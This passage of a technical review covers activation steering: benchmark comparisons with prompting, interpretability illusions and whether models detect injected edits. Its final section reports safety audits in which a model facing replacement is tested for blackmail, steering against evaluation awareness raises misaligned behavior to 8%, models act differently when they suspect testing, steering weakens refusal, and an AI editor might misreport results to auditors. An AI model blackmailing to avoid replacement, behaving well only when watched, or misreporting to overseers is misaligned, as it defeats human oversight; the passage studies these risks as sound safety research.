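The agent should also record the type of edit. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated part of the original research on the Mary and John circuit. They patched single heads with activations from altered prompts and confirmed that the three heads credited with copying the right name had the strongest effects. But when they replaced the output of all three with its average, the model's preference for the right name barely changed, from 3.484 to 3.520. An agent that ran only the second experiment could reasonably conclude that the heads don't matter.

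Murano has no standard place to record why an experiment was run. The circuit agent recorded its hypotheses and its purpose for each tool call, and a reviewer would need that log alongside the results to tell whether a finding came from a planned test or from luck.

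## How the edits are scored and how they compare with prompting

A simpler alternative to an editor that takes an instruction in words is to put those words in the target model's prompt. Published comparisons differ on which works better. FLAS beat prompting on AxBench, but in a broader test of 23 methods, published in October 2026, no activation editor had a clear advantage. The two tests measured different things, and the researchers trained the editors on different amounts of data.

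### Where AxBench's concepts and answers come from

Wu and colleagues built AxBench mostly from generated text. The concepts are labels of SAE features in Gemma 2, and many describe single tokens or local patterns because many features respond to those. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that show it and 72 that avoid it. Researchers train their editors on this text and test them on new requests.

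GPT-4o-mini was told to relate each of these answers to the concept, even if the result was not fully coherent. An editor trained on such answers learns to include the concept whether or not it makes sense. This may help explain why FLAS invented statistics when its concept was "numerical references".

For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini expanded each label into a paragraph, sometimes with examples. This gave the baseline help from a stronger model, which the editors also had through their training answers.

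A poor label can lower a method's score even if its edits work. SAE features did much better after relabelling in *Steering LLMs?*, which therefore calls itself a partial rebuttal of Wu and colleagues.

### What the score misses

AxBench tests only whether an edit can add a concept. If the concept is absent, the concept score is 0, which makes the total 0. An edit that successfully stopped the target model from using jargon would therefore score 0. Suppression needs a separate test, especially because Goodfire found that preventing a behavior often takes more features than producing it.

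The answers are also short, with a standard limit of 128 tokens, or about a hundred words, so the benchmark doesn't penalize a model that would start repeating itself in the third paragraph. The concepts are short phrases without the conditions or exceptions found in many real instructions, such as "Use formal English, except when quoting the customer."

The only side effects AxBench scores are changes in relevance and fluency, and neither depends on whether an answer is true. Auto Steer's loss of accuracy on exam questions would therefore not affect its AxBench score, except where the text also became less fluent.

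On the public leaderboard, Wu and colleagues list HyperSteer first, with an average of 0.917, and prompting second, with 0.894. But HyperSteer's average covers only two of the four combinations of model and layer that prompting's covers. On those two, prompting averages 0.903, which reduces HyperSteer's lead from 0.023 to 0.014. The scores are also for concepts that HyperSteer saw in training.

### GPT-4o-mini as writer and judge

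Sun and colleagues state that GPT-4o-mini both wrote HyperSteer's training answers and scored its output. FLAS was trained on the same kind of data and also scored by GPT-4o-mini, which may give higher scores to text that resembles its own.

The judge may also interpret ambiguous labels the same way the editor does. "Numerical references", for example, could mean citing figures or talking about numbering systems. The editor learns the interpretations that GPT-4o-mini's training answers favor, and the judge probably favors the same ones. A target model with only a prompt has to infer the intended meaning from a paragraph. Some of an editor's lead could therefore come from matching this judge's interpretations, and a different judge might score it lower.

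Wu and colleagues checked the judge against people. According to Yang and colleagues, five participants each marked 30 edited answers from six methods applied to Gemma-2-9B. The participants' marks had a correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's, so the judge's marks matched a person's about as well as another person's did.

That is a low standard, because a correlation of 0.57 means one person's marks account for only about a third of the variation in another's. The check was also small, and it predates HyperSteer and FLAS, so it can't show whether the judge favors editors trained on the judge's own writing.

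### SteerScope's fifteen metrics

For their test suite, SteerScope, Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the training answers and the prompts, and a different model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the results. They compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, including HyperSteer, FLAS, two forms of prompting and two forms of fine-tuning.

One of the fifteen metrics is the concept mark from AxBench. Eleven measure side effects:

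- relevance and fluency, as in AxBench
- general knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics and obedience to checkable instructions
- truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The last three measure how well a method works in other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it receives.

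To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues subtract the edited model's score on each metric from the unedited model's, divide by the metric's range, and average the results:

combined side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁)/11

Suppose an edit lowers fluency from 1.8 to 1.6 out of 2 and mathematics accuracy from 60% to 50%. Each loss is 0.1 of its range, so if nothing else changes, the combined side effect is 0.2/11, or about 0.018.

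An average like this can hide serious damage. If mathematics accuracy fell from 60% to 10% and nothing else changed, the combined side effect would be only 0.045. An improvement on one metric also cancels a loss on another. At low strengths, some edits did slightly raise Gemma-2-2B's score on MMLU, the knowledge test. Reversing the direction of the edit removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain probably came from the particular concept rather than from any small disturbance.

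### More of the concept, more damage

Earlier comparisons usually scored each method at a single strength. Yang and colleagues tested up to fourteen strengths per method and plotted a curve of concept score against combined side effect for each adjustable method. Along most curves, the two rise together.

No activation method produced more of the concept than prompting did without causing more side effects. The strongest competitor, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. For these figures, Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using the same concepts and requests they scored it on. This favors adjustable methods over prompting, which has no strength setting, but none of them outperformed it on both measures.

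A user who needs a very strong effect might reasonably prefer A-PSR to prompting, because it showed more of the concept, though it also did more damage. But wording can also make a prompt stronger. Yang and colleagues' second prompting method used one blunt sentence telling the target model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense. In a smaller test on Gemma-2-9B, this sentence raised the concept mark by 1.45 points, more than any activation method did, but lowered relevance by 0.51. The more carefully written prompts raised the concept mark by 1.08 and lowered relevance by only 0.04.

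### Editors that imitate a prompt

A-PSR is a version of Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR). Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) developed PSR in *Steer Like the LLM*, based on the observation that prompting is a kind of activation steering. An instruction in the prompt changes the activation at every later token by an amount that varies from token to token, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at each one.

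Suppose the instruction changes one token's activation from (1, 1) to (4, 1) and another's from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1). A fixed vector equal to the average change, (1.6, 0), is too weak for the first token and too strong for the second. PSR learns a direction r and a gate g, which reads the activation and sets the amount for each token:

h → h + α g(h) r

Here α is the overall strength. Training makes the edits resemble the changes that the prompt causes. Heyman and Vandeputte argue that PSR can outperform prompting on average because it learns from cases where prompting succeeds. In their own tests, it came close to or exceeded prompting. A-PSR edits every layer, while a weaker version, S-PSR, edits only one.

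PSR needs new training for each instruction, so unlike HyperSteer and FLAS, it can't carry out a new one immediately. It also replaces single instructions rather than full system prompts. Like PSR, DIAL's editor learns to imitate a prompted model, but it can follow instructions that weren't in its training data. It scored within 0.024 of prompting on held-out concepts.

### Requests in four other languages

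To see whether the edits work outside their training conditions, Yang and colleagues gave the target models matching requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They used 50 concepts about text, with 20 requests for each. The table gives the gain in AxBench score over the unedited model in English, then the average gain in the other four languages, then the share of the English gain that remained:

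| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.844 / 0.846 / 100% | 1.028 / 0.978 / 95% |
| Blunt prompt | 0.601 / 0.591 / 98% | 0.985 / 0.848 / 86% |
| A-PSR | 0.947 / 0.867 / 92% | 1.180 / 1.134 / 96% |
| HyperSteer | 0.584 / 0.335 / 57% | 0.913 / 0.698 / 76% |
| FLAS | 0.615 / 0.262 / 43% | 0.854 / 0.597 / 70% |

HyperSteer and FLAS failed in different ways on the 2B model. FLAS produced the concept much less, and its gain in concept score fell from 1.06 to 0.47. HyperSteer produced as much of the concept as before, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.34 to 0.72 points and its loss of fluency from 0.16 to 0.45. An editor trained only on English answers might well fail in either way.

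Both editors did better on the larger model, where FLAS's gain in the concept mark fell only from 1.15 to 1.01. So the target model's size or ability seems to matter as well as the editor.

A-PSR scored higher than prompting in every column, including those for other languages. Prompting's advantage in the main SteerScope comparison therefore depends on side effects that AxBench doesn't measure. The percentages can mislead when the English gain is small. On Gemma-2-9B, a linear probe kept 123% of its English gain, but that gain was only 0.212.

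### Why FLAS beat prompting on one test and lost on the other

Jin and colleagues reported that FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B and prompting scored 0.762. In SteerScope's English test, FLAS gained 0.615 and prompting gained 0.844, so the ranking reversed even in English.

The most important difference is probably the amount of training. Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on about 16,000 concepts, while Yang and colleagues used 500. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, FLAS scored below prompting when trained on 1,900 concepts, so its lower score than prompting in SteerScope is consistent with their results. The SteerScope result is weak evidence of how the fully trained version would do.

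The prompts also differed. Jin and colleagues took their prompting score from earlier papers, while Yang and colleagues used new prompts from DeepSeek-V3.2. A gain of 0.844 means a total score of at least 0.844, which is higher than 0.762. The comparison is rough because the concepts were not the same, but part of FLAS's large lead on the 2B model may come from a weak baseline.

Jin and colleagues also allowed answers twice as long as Yang and colleagues did, which gives an editor more room to bring in the concept.

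FLAS's marks in SteerScope show how the two results are compatible. In English on the 2B model, it raised the concept mark by 1.06 points, slightly more than prompting's 0.96, but it lowered the mark for relevance to the question by 0.67, compared with 0.11 for prompting. Training on more concepts might correct the loss of relevance in English, but nobody has shown that it would also help with requests in Korean.

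### How much data the editors need

SteerScope measures sample efficiency as the share of a method's full gain that remains when it trains on fewer examples per concept:

sample efficiency = 100 × gain with n examples / gain with all 144 examples

If an editor gains 0.8 with all the examples and 0.6 with 36 of them, its sample efficiency at 36 is 75%. HyperSteer kept a large share of its gain with a few examples per concept, while FLAS and A-PSR needed more.

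With 24 examples per concept, HyperSteer gained 0.25 on the 2B model and 0.71 on the 9B model, while FLAS gained 0.05 and 0.17. Prompting, which needs no examples, gained 0.79 and 1.06 on the same test. A-PSR did well, gaining 0.63 and 0.91, even though it was still short of its full strength.

The number of examples per concept matters to whoever trains an editor, but the number of different concepts in the training set probably matters more to someone who types a new instruction, since they supply no examples. SteerScope does not vary the number of concepts. It also trains and tests each method on the same concepts, so it doesn't measure whether HyperSteer or FLAS can follow a new instruction, which is their main advantage over methods such as A-PSR.

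### Changing the weights and thresholds

SteerScope's combined score weights all eleven side effects equally. To test this choice, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. For each set, they checked whether any other method, at any strength, had both a higher concept mark and a lower combined side effect than prompting.

No other method beat prompting on both measures when the weights were close to equal. When every combination of weights was equally likely, another method did so in fewer than 0.2% of draws. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, this rose to 11% of draws on the 2B model and 8% on the 9B model. A user who cares about one or two side effects could therefore reasonably choose a different method. Methods also ranked differently on different metrics. For instance, those that rarely caused false refusals were often no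 better on the other metrics, and sometimes worse.

The ranking can also change with the minimum quality required. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measures each method's largest effect at strengths that keep both fluency and adherence to the request above a threshold. In one comparison, the paper's own method led when the threshold was 75, 80 or 85 out of 100. At 90, it increased the target behavior by 17%, while another method, Linear-AcT, increased it by 25%. Weak methods often have an advantage at strict thresholds because they change the answers so little.

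### Other tests from 2026

Yang and colleagues describe several other new benchmarks, each covering part of what AxBench omits. FaithSteer-BENCH tests whether an edit still works when conditions change after deployment, and whether the target model keeps its other abilities. It scores each method at one strength chosen in advance and does not measure side effects on fluency or safety. SteeringSafety tests for unintended changes in nine areas of safety. SteerEval varies how broad or specific the requested behavior is, and CLaS-Bench covers 32 languages.

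Testing for a fixed list of side effects will still miss some. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering towards behavior A could increase B, while steering towards B reduced A. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of these effects, so comparing vectors is a poor way to decide what to check. The paper's method predicts which behaviors an edit will increase or reduce, which could help researchers choose side effects to test for each instruction.

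Prompting also did better in a test unrelated to AxBench. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that produces a marker more often when the context suggests an evaluation. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, while steering vectors had less effect. But telling the model that it was deployed worked much less well, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

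### What a fair test needs

A fair test of an instructed editor would use instructions that the editor has never seen, written by people rather than taken from SAE labels. Some should be requests for the target model to stop doing something, and others should contain exceptions or several requirements. The tasks should be in more than one language and include questions that need long answers and questions with known correct answers.

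Prompting should be tested with equal care, on the same target model and requests, using several wordings that range from mild to blunt. Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on Qwen3-4B, where it scored 0.960, but compared that result with the prompting score for Gemma-2-2B. Without a prompting score for Qwen3-4B, the comparison doesn't show which method a Qwen user should choose.

The model that judges the results should be different from the one that wrote the training answers, and people should check the judge on answers from the editors under test. Researchers should either fix the edit strength in advance or publish results across the full range of strengths, with the individual side effects as well as their average. They should also report how consistently an edit works across requests. FLAS's scores on Gemma-2-2B varied more between requests for the same concept (standard deviation about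 0.43) than its average scores varied between concepts (about 0.24), so an instruction that works for one request may fail for another.

Finally, the test should cover the reasons for editing activations instead of prompting. Supporters of steering point out that users can override a prompt and that a model may forget it during a long conversation. AxBench and SteerScope test neither problem. A direct comparison would give one copy of the target model an instruction in its prompt and apply the same instruction to another copy as an edit. Both conversations would continue for many turns before the user asks for the opposite behavior, and the test would then measure how much of the original effect remains in each.

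## What a successful edit proves and what it does not

If a person tells an editor to make the target model treat the user as a child, and the target model begins to answer in short, simple sentences, the edit has changed the model's behavior. It may not have changed the model's representation of the user's age, because an edit that only made the model's language simpler would have the same result.

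A developer who only wants simple answers can stop there. But researchers often use edits as evidence about what a model represents or how it would normally behave, and for that they need several further premises:

1. An equally large change in some other direction would not have had the same effect.
2. The edited activation resembles the ones that real prompts produce, so the model's response to it is a guide to its ordinary behavior.
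3. The edit acts on the information that the model normally uses about the user's age.
4. The edit changes that information and leaves the model to work out the answer, instead of inserting the short words directly.
5. The model is not reacting to the interference itself.
6. The edit has not changed some other trait that would explain the answers.

A high AxBench score establishes none of these.

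### States that no prompt can produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steering almost always moves activations to values that no prompt could produce. The proof starts from the fact that a model can receive only finitely many prompts, because its vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite. With two possible tokens and a limit of two tokens, there are six prompts, and so at most six reachable activations at the last token of a given layer. A steering vector moves one of these exactly onto another only if it equals the difference between them, so at most 30 steering vectors can do this. A real model has far more prompts, but its reachable activations are still separate points in a continuous space of thousands of dimensions.

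Researchers usually compute steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the theorem also covers vectors that are the difference between two average activations, provided each average includes at least two prompts. With only one prompt on each side, adding the vector to one prompt's activation could give exactly the other's. Even a vector designed to reproduce another prompt's activation at one token will almost certainly fail to do so at the next.

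The proof treats the squared distance between a steered and an unsteered activation as a function of the model's weights. If the network is smooth enough, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only for a set of weights with probability 0. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, so the second case holds. The result assumes a smooth activation function such as GELU, random initial weights, a finite number of training steps and exact arithmetic. Real models use rounded numbers, but the experimental results also held for a model with heavily rounded weights.

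The theorem covers only exact matches between steered and reachable activations. Adding a billionth to one number in an activation would almost certainly also produce an unreachable state, but nobody would expect so small a change to affect the answer. The distance between steered and reachable activations matters more, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

Their experiments steered three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, either to weaken refusal or to add an "evil" persona. A search algorithm then tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, looking for a prompt that produced the same activations. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but for steered ones it found no match even at the first token. The closest token was usually the original one, and running the model on the closest prompt produced an unsteered answer.

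That search covered only prompts of the original length. Mishra and colleagues also tried longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. With 32 or more examples, the model began to comply, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. Two very different internal states can therefore lead to similar behavior.

When steering makes a model give harmful answers, it shows what a person with access to the activations can do, but it isn't evidence that an ordinary user could do the same with a prompt. On Llama-3-8B, steering produced harmful answers to 99% of requests, and a simple attack that set the first word of the answer produced them for 93%. On a version with extra safety training, steering still succeeded 91% of the time, while the first-word attack never succeeded.

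### Switching on an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a tiny network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and then computes:

output = 2 × second number + third number

The output always equals the input. The network does not use the first number, and the second is always 0, so only the third carries information to the output.

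Running the network on 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1), and running it on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third number from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction halfway between the first two numbers also gives an output of 5. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along that direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding this part to the first activation gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

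The patch reads the new input from a number that doesn't affect the network's output and writes it to one that is normally inactive. Patching either number alone leaves the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction inside one layer's feedforward network. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Yet patching the entire activation at that point, which includes the direction, slightly strengthened the preference.

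When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the patch's effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same check reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, where anything above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. A second method, based on the attention heads that copy the name, also found an effective direction in the residual stream. Most instruction-following editors work in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. But HyperSteer and FLAS, like DAS, learn from the target model's output, so their training does not rule it out.

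In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" because they see such pathways as simply facts about how networks distribute information. They also applied the check to the third number in the tiny network, which is the correct answer, and the patch's effect on the output fell from 4 to 0.8.

The check fails in that network, though the figure of 0.8 depends on how you apply the check. Removing the ignored part shortens the direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps an effect of 1.6 and the correct one keeps 0.8. Rescaling to length 1 restores the full effect of 4 for both. Neither version of the check identifies the correct direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, because rotating its three numbers can make the misleading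 direction the correct one.

The dispute about GPT-2 is harder to settle. Wu and colleagues note that the patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, whereas successful searches in their own work reach about 85%. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components share the task, so a component that removes half of the preference is still important. The better evidence is that patching the whole activation didn't have the same effect. The model therefore doesn't normally use that layer to pass on the names' positions, unless two opposing signals cancel out there, which Makelov and colleagues consider unlikely.

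### An editor that supplies the answer

An editor trained on the target model's output can also succeed by inserting the right words. HyperDAS restricts what its editor can read and edit because of this risk. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of stimulating neurons that make a model say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model replies "I am thinking about love", but it may only have begun a natural sentence and then produced the word that the edit favored. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) makes the same point about adding a "bread" vector in a late layer.

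*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) computed vectors for plausible wrong answers to 150 factual questions. Adding these vectors to the activations of five ordinary models made them give the chosen wrong answer between 14% and 33% of the time, averaged over six strengths. Because each vector was computed from the wrong answer itself, these results don't show that the models' knowledge of the subject changed.

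A better test is to ask the target model about a consequence that the editor could not have written directly into the activations. If the edit makes the target model treat the user as a child, the model should also say that the user is too young to rent a car, even though the editor was never given that question. The test that changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description is persuasive for this reason.

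Shuffling the instructions tests whether an editor uses them at all. An editor that also reads the user's request, as HyperSteer's best version does, could learn which answers usually suit which requests and ignore the instruction. To check for this, researchers can pair each request with an instruction meant for another one. If the target model still gives the answer that suited the original instruction, the editor is not using the instruction. If the answer changes to suit the new instruction, the editor is using it, but may still be inserting words.

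### A target model that notices the edit

Mishra and colleagues mention a safety test in which Anthropic used steering to suppress Claude 4.5's awareness of being evaluated. The model had given almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but with one steering vector its rate of misaligned behavior reached 8%. This suggests that the awareness had been improving its behavior, although if the model can detect the steering, the change could partly be a reaction to the interference.

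Lindsey's experiments, first published in 2025, tested whether Claude models could notice an inserted concept. The researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. For a word such as "bread", the injected vector was the activation for "Tell me about bread" minus the average for other words. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injection and named the concept before the edit had made it use the word, because after that it could have worked out the concept from its own text.

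At the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. Random vectors worked less well. The model noticed none until they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and then it noticed only 9 out of 100.

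When the prompt didn't explain the experiment and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 answers out of 50 suggested that it had noticed. These models would therefore probably have missed most edits in an ordinary experiment. Later work found that this depends heavily on the prompt and on training:

- Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, gave a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even when the model denied an injection, its middle layers contained clear signs of one.
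- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* removed the refusal direction from Gemma-3-27B, which raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Refusal training may teach models to deny having thoughts at all.
- Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Qwen2.5-32B to detect edits. Detection of held-out concepts rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, with no false alarms.

Noticing an edit didn't help the trained models resist it. They gave the chosen wrong answers more often than before training, and for Gemma-2-9B the rate rose from 14% to 40%. One reason is that the untrained models often became incoherent under strong edits, while the trained ones stayed fluent and repeated the wrong answer. The models also didn't learn to detect every kind of edit. Gemma-2-9B detected vectors similar to those in its training, but almost never those from principal component analysis, which pointed in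 quite different directions.

The models may notice that something is odd without knowing what it is. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition with no edit, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Given a choice between a manipulated prompt, an edited activation and no manipulation, it did little better than chance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that models are much better at detecting an edit than at identifying it, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests with 821 concepts.

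Models can do better at locating an edit. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, inserted a concept at one of ten tokens and asked the model which token had been edited, with "none" as another option. On concepts that had been easy to locate in earlier trials, three models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing among the tokens. Accuracy fell below 10% with random vectors of the same size, and it was also low when the concept appeared as a written word instead of an edit.

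Locating an edit may not require much introspection. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, trained a simple classifier to find which of nine sentences an edit had changed. On an untrained OLMo 3 model, the classifier was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Early in the model's training, the classifier reached 98% while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of training, the model was right 90% of the time.

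Even an untrained network can therefore pass on a trace of an edit, although these edits were four times as large as a typical activation. Testing an editor requires more than asking the target model whether it was edited. Its answer may be no even when the edit has left a clear trace in its activations, and that trace could still affect its behavior.

### Changes to refusal, bias and truthfulness

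An edit can also produce the requested behavior by changing something else. Yang and colleagues found that side effects tend to grow with the intended effect. Some side effects involve safety even when the instruction does not.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, and measured how often the models answered harmful requests. Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed this rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a simple jailbreak in the prompt, the changes were much larger, with the rate rising by as much as 57 points or falling by as much as 50.

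The main cause seems to be overlap with the refusal direction. In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between a steering vector and that direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the vector's effect on safety. Vectors pointing away from refusal made the models easier to jailbreak. One vector pointing towards refusal also made them reject harmless requests. So if an instruction to be more open makes a model answer a question it used to refuse, the vector may simply have weakened refusal.

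Li and colleagues tested this by ablating the refusal direction from each steering vector r, rather than from the activation, before applying the vector. This reduced the average effect on safety by only 11% to 25%, so the overlap is not the only cause. Later layers may recreate the removed part, or refusal may involve several directions. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) also concludes that removing one known direction is not enough, but finds that the harmful part of a vector can be separated from the useful part. *STR* (2026) instead trains a replacement for part of the model's computation so that steering does less damage to behaviors specified in advance.

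Steering one behavior can change others. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) tested five methods for reducing refusal, hallucination or bias in three main models and measured the effects on other traits. Suppressing refusal often made the models more sycophantic. Steering against hallucination shifted one model's political views to the left and another's to the right. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, so a test of general ability would have missed most of these side effects. Applying an edit only to relevant prompts usually reduced the side effects but didn't eliminate them.

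### What each control can exclude

No single control covers all six premises. Each one removes a particular alternative explanation:

| Control | What it can exclude | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal size | Any change that large has the same effect | The direction matters, but for another reason |
| Shuffled instructions | The editor ignores the instruction | The editor follows it by inserting the answer |
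| Hand-written text in the prompt | The target model's report of an edit is only a reaction to unusual content | The model detects the edit without knowing what changed |
| Wrong layer or token | The edit works equally well anywhere | The edit uses an inactive pathway at the chosen place |
| Second method | The result depends on one method's quirks | Both methods share the same flaw |
| Question hidden from the editor | The editor wrote that answer in advance | A side effect happens to produce the right answer |

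Vectors of equal size can disturb a model by different amounts, as Lindsey's results with random vectors show. A random vector may have no effect simply because later layers are largely insensitive to it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* therefore makes a stricter comparison, using sham edits that match the real ones in their impact on the model.

A second method is most useful if it finds its direction in a different way. DAS and HyperDAS both learn from the target model's output, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between DAS and a direction derived from particular attention heads. The second method should also have similar side effects. Siu and colleagues used two methods to steer Llama-3.1-8B away from making unsupported claims. One also reduced how often the model contradicted the text it was given, while the other increased it. A researcher who had tried only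 the first might have concluded that the model handles both kinds of error in the same way.

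## What is risked when an AI chooses and judges the interventions

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the model's activations, one description called the situation a "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

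If a model refuses to blackmail someone during a test, an auditor can't tell whether it refused because it wouldn't blackmail anyone or because it suspected it was being tested. To find out, the auditor could lower the model's suspicion and rerun the test, for example by telling an AI editor to "make the model act as if it were not being tested". If the editor reports that the model still refused every time, and the auditor then approves the model for release, that decision depends on how the editor interpreted the request, which edit it chose and how honestly it described the results.

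### How laboratories lower a model's suspicion

Models can often distinguish tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering this awareness in models that reason before they answer changed their compliance with harmful requests.

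Anthropic has used such edits on at least two models before release. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SAE features related to evaluations and with vectors from pairs of prompts that described a scenario as real or fictional. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested. In the same audit, one vector raised the rate of misaligned behavior to 8%.

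Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more detail about the audit of Claude Opus 4.6:

1. Researchers took a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a matching prompt for comparison.
2. They subtracted the activations for the second prompt from those for the first, at every layer.
3. They steered against the resulting vectors at every layer while the model took nine alignment tests. The strength ranged from 0 to 0.1, where 1 is the average length of an activation at the middle layer.

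When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later analyzed the transcripts, they found almost no suspicion in six of the nine tests, even without steering. In the other three, suspicion fell steadily as steering strength increased, both in the model's own words and in the NLA descriptions.

In both audits, researchers built the vectors themselves. An AI editor would take over some or all of their decisions:

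| Decision | Opus 4.6 audit | HyperSteer | Agent with full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the request means | Researchers, through their two prompts | Editor, from its training examples | Agent |
| Where to edit | Researchers | The editor's builders | Agent |
| How strongly to edit | Researchers, over a range | Editor | Agent, perhaps after many attempts |
| Whether the edit worked | Researchers, later with language-model graders | Judge model | Agent |
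| What to report | Researchers | The person running it | Agent |

The last column goes further than most published experiments. In AuditBench, for instance, the agent chose only the questions.

### A misread request

The instruction "Act as if you were not being tested" could mean that the model should believe the situation is real, that it should believe nobody is watching, or only that it should stop mentioning tests. Each meaning would need a different edit. An editor like HyperSteer returns a vector of a few thousand numbers, and the auditor can't tell from the numbers which meaning the edit follows.

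*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates two suspicions that Qwen3-32B expressed in its reasoning, that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions and that the user was testing its limits. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it expressed suspicion of a test of ability.

Suppose a model complies with 70% of harmful requests when it suspects a test of its ability, 35% when it suspects a test of its limits, and 50% when it suspects nothing. If 80% of its suspicions are about limits and 20% are about ability, it complies 42% of the time when it suspects a test. An edit that removed all suspicion would raise this to 50%. But an edit that only turned suspicions about ability into suspicions about limits would lower it to 35%, and the auditor would conclude that the model was safer than it is.

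The difference between the two kinds of suspicion has been measured, but the claim that an editor would confuse them is an inference. Editors have confused simpler instructions, such as the one about punctuation.

Misreading the request as "stop mentioning tests" would be especially hard to notice, because a judge that reads only the answers would count it as a success. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitoring a model's output will miss any suspicion the model acts on but doesn't state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

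Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample 50 tokens from each response, describe the activations there, and count the transcript as suspicious if any description mentions an evaluation. If 2% of descriptions do so, and they are independent, this measure flags 64% of transcripts (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Halving the share to 1% lowers this only to 39%. On the blackmail test, the measure detected less suspicion than the model stated openly, because 50 tokens can miss a short remark in a response of several thousand. The researchers therefore recommend it only for comparing conditions. The model's actual belief is unobservable, so neither a person nor an AI editor can check directly that the edit removed it.

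### Blind spots that the editor shares with its target

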